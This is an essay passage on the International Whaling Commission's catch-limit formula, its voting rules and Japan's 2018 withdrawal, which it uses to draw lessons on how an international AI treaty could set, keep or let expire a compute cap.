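By 1993 the whole committee supported the formula, but the Commission declined to adopt it at its Kyoto meeting that year. The committee's chairman, Philip Hammond of Britain's Sea Mammal Research Unit, resigned. The reasons "were nothing to do with science, they were political", he said in The Independent's *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*. In his resignation letter, he asked what a scientific committee was for if the Commission treated its unanimous advice "with contempt".

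In a letter to The Independent, *Politics and science in the whaling debate*, a reader replied by asking whether Hammond expected a minority of whaling nations to dominate the Commission. The reader had a point, since scientists can say how many whales a stock can lose but not whether anybody should kill them. But Hammond's complaint was narrower. The Commission had asked for the work, and adopting the formula would not have committed it to ending the moratorium.

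A year later the Commission accepted the formula in its *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994). But the resolution also confirmed that nobody should apply the formula until the Schedule contained a complete management scheme, including inspectors and observers. This condition was justified because the formula depends on honest catch records, and members had just learned that the Soviet Union had hidden large catches, including blue and right whales.

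But the condition meant the formula could not take effect without another three-quarters vote. Members negotiated the scheme for twelve years, discussing how many observers to put on boats, how to track ships, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, and who would pay. In 2004 the Commission's chairman proposed a package that would have limited commercial whaling to national waters for an initial period, such as five years, and ended the moratorium on a fixed date. Some governments rejected any link between finishing the scheme and lifting the ban, according to *The 'moratorium'*, the International Whaling Commission's own account. Without that link, the whaling countries had little reason to accept the inspections. By 2006 the talks were at an impasse.

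The Commission also sets the Scientific Committee's agenda by simple majority. In 1997 it passed a resolution instructing the Committee not to work on applying the formula to minke whales in the Southern Hemisphere unless the Commission asked. Goodman reports that this instruction still stood twenty years later. A simple majority could therefore prevent the calculations that other members would have needed to argue for a different limit.

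Norway and Iceland have calculated their own catch limits, and in 2018 the EU called on them to use the version of the formula approved by the International Whaling Commission. Iceland answered that the scientists had offered a range of settings and that it did not have to use the one the EU preferred. A government that aims for a smaller whale population in a century can allow larger catches now, so whoever chooses the settings can loosen the limit without changing the formula.

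### Counting and recruiting votes

The table gives the votes on some of the main attempts to change the Schedule. The figures for 2004 come from the International Whaling Commission's *2004 Annual Meeting* (2004), and those for 2018 from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 September 2018* (2018).

| Year | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Share of votes cast | Result |
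|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Zero commercial limits | 25 | 7 | 5 | 78% | Adopted |
| 2004 | New sanctuary in the South Atlantic | 26 | 22 | 4 | 54% | Failed |
| 2004 | End the Southern Ocean sanctuary and allow 2,914 minke whales | 19 | 30 | 2 | 39% | Failed |
| 2005 | Japan's management scheme, ending the moratorium | 23 | 29 | 5 | 44% | Failed |
| 2018 | South Atlantic sanctuary again | 39 | 25 | 3 | 61% | Failed |
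| 2018 | New limits for aboriginal hunts | 58 | 7 | 5 | 89% | Adopted |
| 2018 | Japan's reform package | 27 | 41 | 2 | 40% | Failed |

Joining the Commission takes only a written notice to the American government, and a member need not have a whaling industry or even a coast. Each side accuses the other of exploiting this. Goodman claims that opponents of whaling recruited new members from the late 1970s to reach the three-quarters majority they needed in 1982. Japan's critics say it has used its aid budget to buy the votes of poorer countries, which Japan denies, according to an article in The Independent on Iceland's exclusion. In 2018 the Earth Island Institute, a campaign group, accused Japan of bribing landlocked and small Caribbean states to attend. These charges come from interested parties, and growth in membership doesn't prove that anyone paid for it.

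Recruiting new members helps the side that wants to block a change far more than the side that wants to make one. Under a three-quarters rule, each new opponent offsets three supporters. Overcoming the 41 votes against Japan's package in 2018 would have taken 123 votes in favor, but the Commission has only 89 members. Recruitment can still win a simple majority. In 2006, according to Herro's *Another close call for the whaling moratorium*, members voted 33 to 32 for a resolution that called the moratorium "no longer necessary", but a resolution can't change the Schedule. An AI treaty that gave each member one vote would encourage the same recruiting. MIRI's November agreement, with its two-country veto, would avoid it.

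### Japan's last proposal

Japan brought its "Way Forward" package to the 2018 meeting in Florianópolis, Brazil. Under it, a new committee would propose catch limits for stocks that the scientists considered healthy, and later changes to the Schedule would need only a simple majority. India suggested a two-thirds majority as a compromise. Opponents said the package would restart commercial whaling and divide members further. New Zealand disputed the claim that the Commission was failing to set catch limits, because it had set them at zero.

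The package lost by 27 votes to 41, so it would have failed even under the simple majority that Japan wanted. The day before, members had adopted a declaration by 40 votes to 27 that reaffirmed the moratorium, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 13 September 2018* (2018).

Japan's minister said his government would reconsider its position in the Commission, and on 26 December it announced that it was leaving. Members must give notice by 1 January to leave on 30 June. According to Fitzmaurice and Rydberg, Japan justified its decision by saying that the Commission had refused to take "any tangible steps" towards a common position on sustainable whaling. In July 2019 Japan resumed commercial whaling in its own waters and stopped hunting in the Antarctic. Its departure ended the hunt that its opponents had tried hardest to stop, but it also put Japan outside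 the Commission's rules.

The remaining members are no closer to agreement. At the meeting in Hobart, Australia, in autumn 2026, Antigua and Barbuda and four other states proposed a resolution on "sustainable use" that could have led back to commercial whaling. Grenada withdrew the text on the last day, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Alberts, 2026). The proposed South Atlantic sanctuary also failed again. Governments have been arguing over it since the 1990s, according to taz's *„Bittere Bilanz“ für Meeressäuger* (2026).

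### Reasons beyond the size of the stock

Some supporters of the moratorium no longer base their case on how many whales there are. The UK Government has argued that there is "no humane way to kill a whale at sea". The Animal Welfare Institute's *2018* (2018) adds that whales face many threats they did not face when the ban began, and that they keep marine ecosystems healthy. If these arguments are right, the recovery of a stock is not a reason to resume hunting.

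Supporters of whaling answer that the treaty does not provide for such reasons. The IWMC, a group that favours using wildlife, calls the Commission dysfunctional and says it has kept the ban whether or not science supports it. In 2018 Iceland called its opponents' position "whale exceptionalism", because they would not judge whaling as they judge the use of other animals.

On the text alone, the whaling side has the better argument. The convention mentions neither cruelty nor ecosystems, and its stated purpose includes a whaling industry. But it requires only that changes to the Schedule be based on science. It doesn't oblige governments to vote for a change that the science would allow, so they can refuse for any reason. An AI treaty could have the same gap. A country might accept a cap on the understanding that it would rise once researchers could show that larger models were safe. By then,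 other members might want to keep the cap to protect jobs or prevent a concentration of power, and they could do so unless the treaty required an increase.

### The number that applies when nobody agrees

The three-quarters rule did not change in 1982, but the result of a deadlock did. In the two seasons after the 1959 walkout, failure to agree meant no catch limit. After 1982 it meant a limit of zero, so a minority that could previously block only a cut could now block an increase.

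If members had written in 1982 that the zero limits would expire in 1990 unless renewed, supporters would have needed a three-quarters majority again to keep them. In 2018, a declaration that merely reaffirmed the ban won 60% of the vote, so the ban would probably have lapsed at some point.

Aboriginal hunts show how much such a rule matters. Their catch limits did expire, and the communities that depend on the hunts needed three quarters of the votes each time to renew them. The 2018 amendment let these limits renew automatically every six years if the scientists advise that nothing significant has changed and the hunt won't harm the stock. Some Latin American governments opposed this because it would reduce the Commission's scrutiny, but the amendment passed easily. Members of a divided body can evidently agree to change a default when the scientific case is strong and the change disadvantages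 few of them.

A catch limit of zero also stays equally strict however much whaling technology improves. A fixed compute cap becomes less strict as training methods improve, so an AI treaty could lock in its ban as firmly only if the cap kept falling during a deadlock. After forty years of the whaling moratorium, governments that expected to want an AI limit lifted one day would have good reason to insist on an expiry date.
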